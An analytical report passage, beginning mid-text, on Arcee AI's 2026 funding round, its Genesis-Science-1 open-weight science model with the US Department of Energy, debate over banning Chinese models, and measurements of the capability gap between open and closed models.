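The two objections are compatible, because a free model can force down the price of closed ones without earning much for its own developer. An investor who owns shares in both companies could lose on both. The Journal noted that American companies, including OpenAI, had recently cut the prices of some of their best models to compete. Many large funds also had substantial investments to protect. AI start-ups raised $255.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and nearly two thirds of it went to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

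Neither objection explains why investors treated Reflection AI so differently, since it also planned to give away its weights and threatened the closed companies. Reflection had raised more than $2 billion by August, two months before it released its first model. Arcee had already released several models but had raised only about $50 million in total, at a valuation of $240 million. Reflection had founders from Google DeepMind and a large investment from Nvidia. Investors may also have thought that a developer of open models needed billions of dollars to have any chance, in which case Arcee's small budget would have counted against it.

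### The September round

The Journal reported that Arcee expected to close a new funding round soon, so the investors had probably decided to invest before the article appeared. Arcee announced the Series B on 16 September. Vista Equity Partners, Cambium Capital and Emergence led it, and AI10 Ventures, Hitachi, IAG, Microsoft's venture fund M12, P7 and Wipro took part. Arcee did not disclose the amount, but a source told Garfinkle that it was at least $150 million.

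Garfinkle put Arcee's valuation at $1 billion before the new investment, about four times the earlier $240 million. Dina reported that the company announced a valuation above $1 billion. These figures agree if the announced valuation included the $150 million investment. Arcee would then be worth at least $1.15 billion, and the investors in the round would have bought about 13% of it.

The list of investors is consistent with McQuade's story of rejection, since it includes none of the venture firms that dominate Silicon Valley, such as Sequoia or Andreessen Horowitz. About half of the named investors had already backed the company. Emergence led the $24 million round in 2024, and Wipro, M12, Prosperity7 (presumably the P7 on the new list) and Hitachi's venture arm joined the round that McQuade announced in July 2025. M12's participation is a small exception to the argument about conflicts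 of interest, because M12 belongs to Microsoft, which owns a large stake in OpenAI.

Vista, a private equity firm that owns many business software companies, was the most useful newcomer. Garfinkle reported that Arcee would work extensively with those companies. A software company that adds AI features has to pay for every token its customers use, so a cheap model it can adapt and run itself is attractive. If Vista's companies adopt Arcee's models, that would partly answer the doubts about revenue. However, Garfinkle's article gives no figure for Arcee's current revenue, and Vista's introductions may not lead to sales.

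Two developments since the spring had probably helped Arcee with investors. Companies with fast-growing AI bills were turning to cheap Chinese models, which showed demand for open weights, and in July the Department of Energy became an Arcee partner. Trinity's own results had not improved and its OpenRouter traffic had collapsed, so investors were more likely betting on the team and the market than on the existing model.

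Arcee was still much smaller than its competitors. Nusca gave Reflection's valuation as $25 billion, which its chief executive had stated in April. He also reported that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, had reached $50 billion in October after reportedly its last private round before going public. These valuations were roughly 25 and 50 times Arcee's before the round. Even Prime Intellect, which had rented Arcee its training cluster, had raised $130 million in a single round.

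McQuade said Arcee was chasing GLM Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rather than Laguna, from the American start-up Poolside. He argued that the United States must lead in both closed and open models. Flash models are the smaller, cheaper members of Z.ai's GLM family. Matching one would be a sensible commercial goal for a company that competes on low prices, but it would be much easier than matching Z.ai's flagship.

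He also called Arcee "the most efficient lab in the world". The training cost lends some support to this, although DeepSeek trained a larger model with a similar amount of chip time. A model that was trained efficiently can still be inefficient to use, and Trinity-Large-Thinking used a lot of tokens.

### The Genesis Mission

Part of the new money was for Arcee's work with the Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories. The department leads the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The mission is meant to make American research twice as productive within ten years by connecting the laboratories' supercomputers, instruments and data with AI.

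The programme grew quickly. A Chinese account, DeepTech深科技's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026), reported that the department offered $293 million in a first call for projects in March. In July the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal resources and 278 projects, chosen from about 5,000 applications. The Department of Energy (2026) announced the same month that private partners had promised at least another $800 million in computing, access to models, expertise and cash. By October the number of projects had reached 297, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

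Some of the Genesis Mission's funding may have come at the expense of other research. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

The government has a reason to work with AI companies. According to DeepTech深科技, a White House report said that a few companies have the best models and the engineers who can build them, while public laboratories have much of the most valuable scientific data and equipment. The report also warned that giving every scientist an AI assistant could simply produce more papers than reviewers can check.

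### Genesis-Science-1

On 22 July, Arcee and the department announced Genesis-Science-1, or GS1, an open-weight model for scientific research. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) described it as a "trillion-parameter-class" model built on the next generation of Trinity. That would make it about two and a half times as large as Trinity Large and close in size to Amazon's Ergo.

The laboratories want open weights because a team may need to repeat an analysis years later with exactly the same model, run the model on computers with no outside connection, or retrain it for a narrow field such as fusion. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* cautions that each laboratory holding the weights still has to provide permissions, testing and monitoring.

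GS1 is supposed to carry out long computing tasks rather than answer questions about science. Suppose a simulation of a new material stopped halfway, and its logs point to different causes. The model would have to read the logs and the code (which may be decades-old Fortran), decide whether the partial results are usable, repair the fault, restart the run and report what the evidence supports. Arcee plans to train it in "workbenches" that reproduce such situations, with the original code, data, tools and failed runs.

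A separate program will run the model's tool requests in an isolated environment and save the model's progress. It will also record every code change, dataset and intermediate result so that another researcher can check the work. People will approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources. Scientific experts will then judge whether the conclusion is sound and whether the record is complete enough to reproduce it.

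This is an ambitious assignment for Arcee, because Trinity had done badly in independent tests of scientific programming and command-line work. Better training environments could improve both, and Arcee had already tried this on a small scale with Trinity Mini. But Trinity, which does well at customer service, is not an obvious starting point for repairing simulations, and the department will need GS1 to be much better than Trinity at technical work.

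### Outside contributors and computing power

The department did not want to rely on its own data alone. In August the Department of Energy (2026) launched a wider Genesis Open Models Initiative, with GS1 as its first model and Arcee as its first industry partner, and invited universities, companies, laboratories and non-profits to contribute. The Department of Energy (2026) set up two tracks for the first round:

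| Track | Material wanted | Apply by | Deliver by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-stage data | Scientific text, code, documentation and structured data | 14 August | 28 August |
| Post-training data and environments | Expert demonstrations, research tasks, software, tests and grading rules | 25 August | 14 September |

It expected further deadlines every three months. Applicants first send only a description of their material. Reviewers check the material's scientific value and rights, whether experts are available to support it, and whether it will work with the training software, then make a final selection. Contributors keep ownership, set the terms of use, get early access to the model for testing and receive credit in the technical report.

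The department is most interested in tasks that standard tests leave out. A failed run that only three people in the world know how to interpret is valuable for training because it is unlikely to be on the public internet. The terms may also explain why the planned release includes the weights, a technical report and demonstrations, but not the full training data. Publishing data from dozens of owners under different conditions would be difficult.

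Arcee is responsible for the computing power, although the department owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) says the company "will secure the compute", while its other July post says it had already done so. In both, Arcee invites outside companies to offer more. The announcements mention no payment from the department to Arcee, so the September investors may be paying for much of a model that Arcee will give away.

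Trinity's cost gives a rough estimate of GS1's. If GS1 has a trillion parameters, activates the same share of them as Trinity Large and trains on the same 17 trillion tokens, it will need about two and a half times as much computation. On the same cluster, that would take around 80 days and cost $16 million to $24 million at $4 to $6 per chip-hour. Arcee could not have afforded that with the money it had left in January, but easily could with $150 million. Training on more tokens, which is likely for a model meant to compete at the end of 2026, would raise the cost in proportion. The estimate also leaves out post-training, salaries and failed attempts.

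In return, scientists write and grade difficult tasks for Arcee, work that would be expensive to buy, and Arcee gets a reference that other cautious institutions will take seriously. What it learns will probably help later Trinity models.

The government had another open-weight supplier besides Arcee. Reflection had agreed in May to supply its models to the Department of Energy and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), about five months before it released its first model. Nusca's account of the agreement gives no price. It describes Reflection supplying its own models, whereas GS1 is a joint project from the start.

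The War Department blacklisted Anthropic in February but reportedly kept using Claude until around October, partly because Claude was built deeply into a Palantir system the department relied on. Open weights would let an agency keep running a model after a dispute with its developer, but would not make the model easier to remove from the systems built around it.

### Federal policy and the proposed ban

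The federal government had supported open models in principle since the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the month Arcee decided to train its own. The plan argued that open models help start-ups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data, and that American ones could become standards around the world. It left each developer to decide whether to publish weights. It also recommended making it easier for start-ups and academics to get large-scale computing, encouraging small businesses to adopt open models, and testing Chinese models for political bias, which CAISI later did.

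The plan offered more encouragement than money and did not commit the government to buying or building an open model, so GS1 went considerably further.

In the summer of 2026, the debate shifted to whether the US government should ban Chinese models. By December, it had not done so. The main arguments for a ban were the security and political problems that CAISI and Congress had described, and the fear of dependence on Chinese suppliers. A ban would also have given American developers customers who were choosing free Chinese models.

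Opponents could point out that American companies had built products on Qwen and Kimi, and would have had to replace those models with weaker or more expensive ones. American developers would also have lost models they could retrain, as Nous had done with Qwen. And competition from cheap Chinese models was one reason American companies were lowering their prices.

A broader concern was misuse of any powerful model whose weights are public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a blog post that people could use open models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for dangerous requests, block customers and fix weaknesses found later, but no developer can do this for copies that others have downloaded and run themselves. The Journal reported that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI supported open models overall while weighing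 such risks. Both companies sell products that open models undercut, which is a reason to examine their argument carefully but does not make it wrong.

The risk of misuse is a poor argument for banning only Chinese models. A criminal planning to attack a hospital will not obey such a ban, and an attacker abroad is outside American law. If the concern is justified, it applies equally to American models and supports testing every powerful model, including Arcee's, before its developer publishes the weights.

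Nvidia, by contrast, signed an open letter in July that asked for more support for open models and urged policymakers not to impose restrictions too early. The company also had a commercial interest in the spread of open models. There is a reasonable case for waiting, since a rule written for today's models may later cover harmless ones, and published weights let outside researchers find faults that a closed company might miss. But the letter's supporters need to address the risk of waiting, because a government that acts only after a model proves dangerous cannot recall copies already downloaded.

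Arcee stood to gain more than most from a ban on Chinese models, but gave the idea only weak support. In its July post, it called DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax and GLM excellent, and wrote that restrictions "can help at the margins" but that building better American models was the more durable answer. Three weeks later it began selling access to Chinese models through its own service. A strict ban would have removed Trinity's strongest competitors, but it could also have closed that business.

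### Arcee's work after April

By 16 November, seven and a half months after launching Trinity-Large-Thinking, Arcee had not released a second-generation Trinity model. On its home page, it still presented Trinity-Large-Thinking as its model for the hardest problems, with Mini and Nano below it, and listed GS1 only as an announcement. Its other news since April had been about licences, storage, funding and access to other developers' models.

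Arcee said in July that GS1 would be built on the next generation of Trinity, so that generation was at least planned. In August, FedScoop's *Energy Department wants to create science-specific AI models* reported that GS1 was under development, and the department had not published the model's size or design. It is unclear whether Arcee will release the new Trinity separately or whether GS1 will be the first version the public can download.

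Arcee promised to release GS1 before the end of 2026, but there was no sign of a release by early December. The schedule was tight from the beginning. If pretraining had started when the first outside data arrived at the end of August and taken 80 days, it would have finished in mid-November. Post-training would then have lasted until January 2027 if it took two months, as it did for Trinity-Large-Thinking. Arcee could have saved time by using a larger cluster, or by starting on general text and adding the scientific material later.

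## How far American open models trailed Chinese ones by December 2026

While Arcee prepared GS1, Chinese developers released several more generations of open models. American models improved quickly too, but in December the best one, Amazon's Ergo, was still about three months behind China's best.

### Chinese releases after April

Chinese labs kept releasing strong open models in the spring of 2026, including three in a single week of April. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro at 54 on the company's index and DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 52. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 scored 60, while Google's Gemma 4 31B, the best open model from outside China at the time, scored about 39.

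Z.ai followed with GLM-5.2 in June. On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, seven times as many as Trinity. Three days later Alibaba previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8, according to Tunguz. Alibaba also published a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 under Apache 2.0. By August MiniMax was announcing open releases again. Developers were using GLM-5.3 by late August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October.

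So the turn to closed models reported in April did not last, but Chinese companies now often sell access to their best models before publishing the weights. Customers could pay to use K3 from 16 July, but Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out that nobody could inspect or run it independently until the weights came out on 27 July. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that Moonshot put that model on sale on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Moonshot kept the promise. Mozilla's September ranking had a category for models with "weights promised, not shipped".

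For a week or two, the developer is the only seller of a model that many people want to try, so other hosts cannot undercut it. This is a mild form of the mixed approach that VentureBeat described in the spring. The delay matters little to a company that wants to run the model itself, unless a developer one day fails to publish the weights.

### Counting the gap in days

Raschka measured the gap between open and closed models in time rather than points. His method has four steps:

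1. Take the open model's score on a common scale.
2. Find the first closed model available to the public that matched or beat that score.
3. Count the days from that closed model's release to the day the open model's weights came out. This is the lag at release.
4. For the current lag, count to today instead.

The common scale is the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate of general capability. Examiners use item response theory to compare pupils who sat different papers. It assigns each model an ability, *θ*, and each question a difficulty, *b*. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is:

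*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and one with ability one unit higher has a 73% chance. Software then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. A model from 2024 and one from 2026 can therefore share a scale even if they took different tests, as long as other models took some of each one's tests.

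The table shows Raschka's figures for the two leaders on 3 December. The dates in the fifth column come from subtracting his day counts.

| Open model | Weights public | Score | First closed model at that score | Its release | Lag at release | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 175 days | 177 days |

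The best closed model that day, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The 84-day difference between the lags is the time between two of Anthropic's releases. It doesn't measure how long Ergo took to match a Chinese open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro had beaten Ergo's score 27 days before Ergo came out, and another Chinese model may have done so earlier. Ergo was better than Kimi K3, China's flagship of the summer. Raschka found K3 95 days behind closed models when its weights came out in July, which matches it with a closed model from late April, and no closed model reached Ergo's score until June. Ergo therefore probably trailed Chinese open models by between four weeks and four months.

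By Raschka's measure, the best American open model was closer to the frontier in 2024 than at the end of 2026. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed models when it came out in July 2024. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025.

An open model's lag also depends on the date of measurement, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi's rose from 64 days to 93 without any change in the model.

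### A rough date for Trinity

Neither Raschka's article nor Artificial Analysis's page on Arcee gives a Progress Index score for Trinity-Large-Thinking, so its lag by this method is unknown. Its autumn score of 11 is from the separate Intelligence Index, whose tests change too often for comparisons over time.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a Capabilities Index that allows a rough comparison if OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stands in for Trinity. Artificial Analysis scored those two models within 1.4 points of each other. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, and OpenAI's closed o1, released in December 2024, more than 15 months before Trinity, scores 142.8. Kimi K2.5, a leading Chinese open model when Arcee released Trinity, scores 148.2. GPT-5 had passed that level by August 2025, about eight months before Trinity's release.

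By this estimate, Trinity trailed the closed models by seven or eight months more than Kimi did, while in December Ergo trailed them by less than three months more than Kimi K3.1 Pro did. The estimate is rough, since Epoch's range for gpt-oss-120b runs from 135 to 148 and Trinity was better than gpt-oss-120b at some kinds of agent work. Even so, the American position had clearly improved since April.

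### Why other measurements differ

Epoch found that from January to May 2026 the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. For each day in that period, it took the best open model so far and looked for the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples.

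That test is generous, and the average lag rose to six months when Epoch required the open model's score to be higher outright. Raschka's method doesn't allow for uncertainty either, so six months is the fairer figure to compare with his.

The choice of tests can affect the measured gap more than the method does. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used almost the same look-back method as Raschka but took its scores from the Intelligence Index. It found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, which put it 3.4 months behind. DeepSeek V4 Pro had been only 2.2 months behind in April, in the middle of the period for which Epoch's stricter average was six months.

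A gap that seems closed on one version of a test can also reappear on a newer one. Kimi K3 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, scoring 88.3 to Sol's 88.8, according to Mozilla. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 13%, as Franzen reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released three months after K3, scored 67% there, slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5.

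Artificial Analysis replaces tests in its Intelligence Index for this reason. It launched version 4.1.1 on 6 August and had reached 5.0.1 by December. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability at 25% each. Mozilla found that the best open model trailed the best closed one by three points, but that gap is from the version in use on 1 September and is not comparable with later scores.

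Mozilla also estimated the lag from the length of tasks that models can complete, using results from the evaluation group METR, and got about 4.4 months. The longest task that closed models can complete 50% of the time had been doubling in length every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). For open models, the doubling time was 3.9 months, which would close the gap if it continued. Mozilla advocates open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla's estimate is still close to Epoch's.

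The choice of starting date has a smaller effect. If Raschka had counted Kimi K3.1 Pro from 23 October, when customers could first use it, the lag at release would have been 52 days instead of 64. The later date is right for a company that will not send its data to Moonshot, but the earlier date is better for comparing the research teams' skill.

All these figures probably understate how far ahead the closed developers are. Raschka and Epoch can count only publicly available models, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones. Epoch adds that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. Lambert similarly guessed in Interconnects that the Artificial Analysis index had become somewhat unrepresentative of the real frontier, though he offered no better measure.

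In some subjects the lag is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites an October finding that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, with GLM-5.3 the best of them. In September they were about seven months behind at working out how to assemble furniture from photographs. The UK government's AI institute put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro has similar gaps. In Moonshot's own comparison, it scored 38.1 on a scientific computing test, while GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1.

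Whether the lag between open and closed models is shrinking depends on how it is measured. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divided the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. It found that in each era, open models took half as long as in the one before to match the era's first closed model, though with three eras this trend rests on only two halvings. By the time an open model matches that first closed model, the closed model's developer has usually released a better one, so matching it sooner doesn't necessarily shorten the typical lag. Epoch's average lag was slightly longer in early 2026 than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025.

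### What developers were using

China's lead looks much larger in usage. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese, according to Mozilla. On 3 August, DeepSeek took first place by number of requests from Google, which had held it for 51 weeks. August was the first month in which an open model led that ranking.

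These figures cover only traffic through OpenRouter, so they exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude in an app and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the ranking somewhat misleading for this reason. Some of the missing traffic goes to open models. Cloutier and colleagues noted that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March.

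In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. This suggests open models are common well beyond OpenRouter, though the question did not separate Chinese models from American ones.

Price probably explains more of the OpenRouter ranking than quality does, but Chinese models are not always cheap. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task in its tests, nearly as much as GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04. In August DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Per million tokens, Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 for input, $10 for output and $0.20 for repeated input. At those prices, the ten-call agent task that would cost 5.7 cents with Ergo would cost about 17 cents. A customer might well accept a model that is three months behind for a third of the price.

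### What explains the distance

The best-supported reason why open models trail closed ones is that their developers have less computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Companies need it for experiments and serving customers as well as for training. The table shows estimates of the computing power used in single training runs. Trinity's estimate is based on its active parameters and training tokens. The others come from Epoch AI, which marks its GPT-5 figure as speculative.

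| Model | Weights | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Closed | 66 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Trinity Large (Arcee) | Open | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

GPT-5 took about seven times as much computation as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which took about seven times as much as Trinity. Arcee therefore trailed the large Chinese developers in computation by about the same factor as they trailed OpenAI, and Trinity's scores are roughly what one would expect from that gap.

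Developers can get more from a small computing budget by using better methods. Moonshot claims that K3's design yields 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of computing, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Epoch doubted in April that such gains could make up for having a tenth of the computing power, because richer companies also have good researchers and can copy what others publish. Given American controls on chip exports, it expected the gap between the two countries to narrow little for two or three years. Huawei has since announced that its chips can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). That helps Moonshot's customers in China, but training a model is much harder than running one.

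Computing power cannot explain why Amazon and Meta trail Moonshot, since both have far more of it. At this level, post-training seems to matter at least as much as model size. Kimi K3.1 Pro is larger than Ergo, with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active, compared with Ergo's 1.1 trillion and 55 billion. But Ergo beat K3 on Raschka's scale, even though K3 had the same total size as K3.1 Pro. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by post-training K3 further, mainly with more reinforcement learning, and the model's Intelligence Index score rose from 44 to 55 in about three months.

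Larger models also need more hardware to run. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reported that K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Holding them takes 20 H100 chips, compared with eight for the smallest version of Ergo.

The evidence for distillation from stronger models is weaker. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, when about 4 billion are enough to distil a model like R1. In experiments with R1 and smaller Qwen models, distillation saved a great deal of computation on mathematics problems and much less on science questions. Epoch tentatively concluded that distillation can make training several times as efficient, but probably not ten times.

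Distillation might also favour Chinese developers over American ones, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict training on their models' answers and can more easily sue a company in California than one in Beijing. This is a guess, since there is no public measure of how much of Kimi's ability came from Claude. The explanation is also limited, because K3.1 Pro improved most at working as an agent, which a model learns largely from its own trial and error.

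The best-supported explanation for why American open models trail Chinese ones is that American companies keep their best models closed. In a separate comparison that includes closed models from both countries, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average.

Meta is the clearest case of a company holding back a model, since it published Muse Spark Open but kept Muse Wonder closed. Muse Wonder scored 1,857 on GDPval-AA and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 1,846, according to Franzen, though Kimi was ahead on the overall index. If Meta had published Muse Wonder's weights, the best American and Chinese open models would have been about level without further research or computing. Moonshot has no such reason to hold back, because a company with a smaller share of the American market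 gains more from giving developers a model they would otherwise never try.
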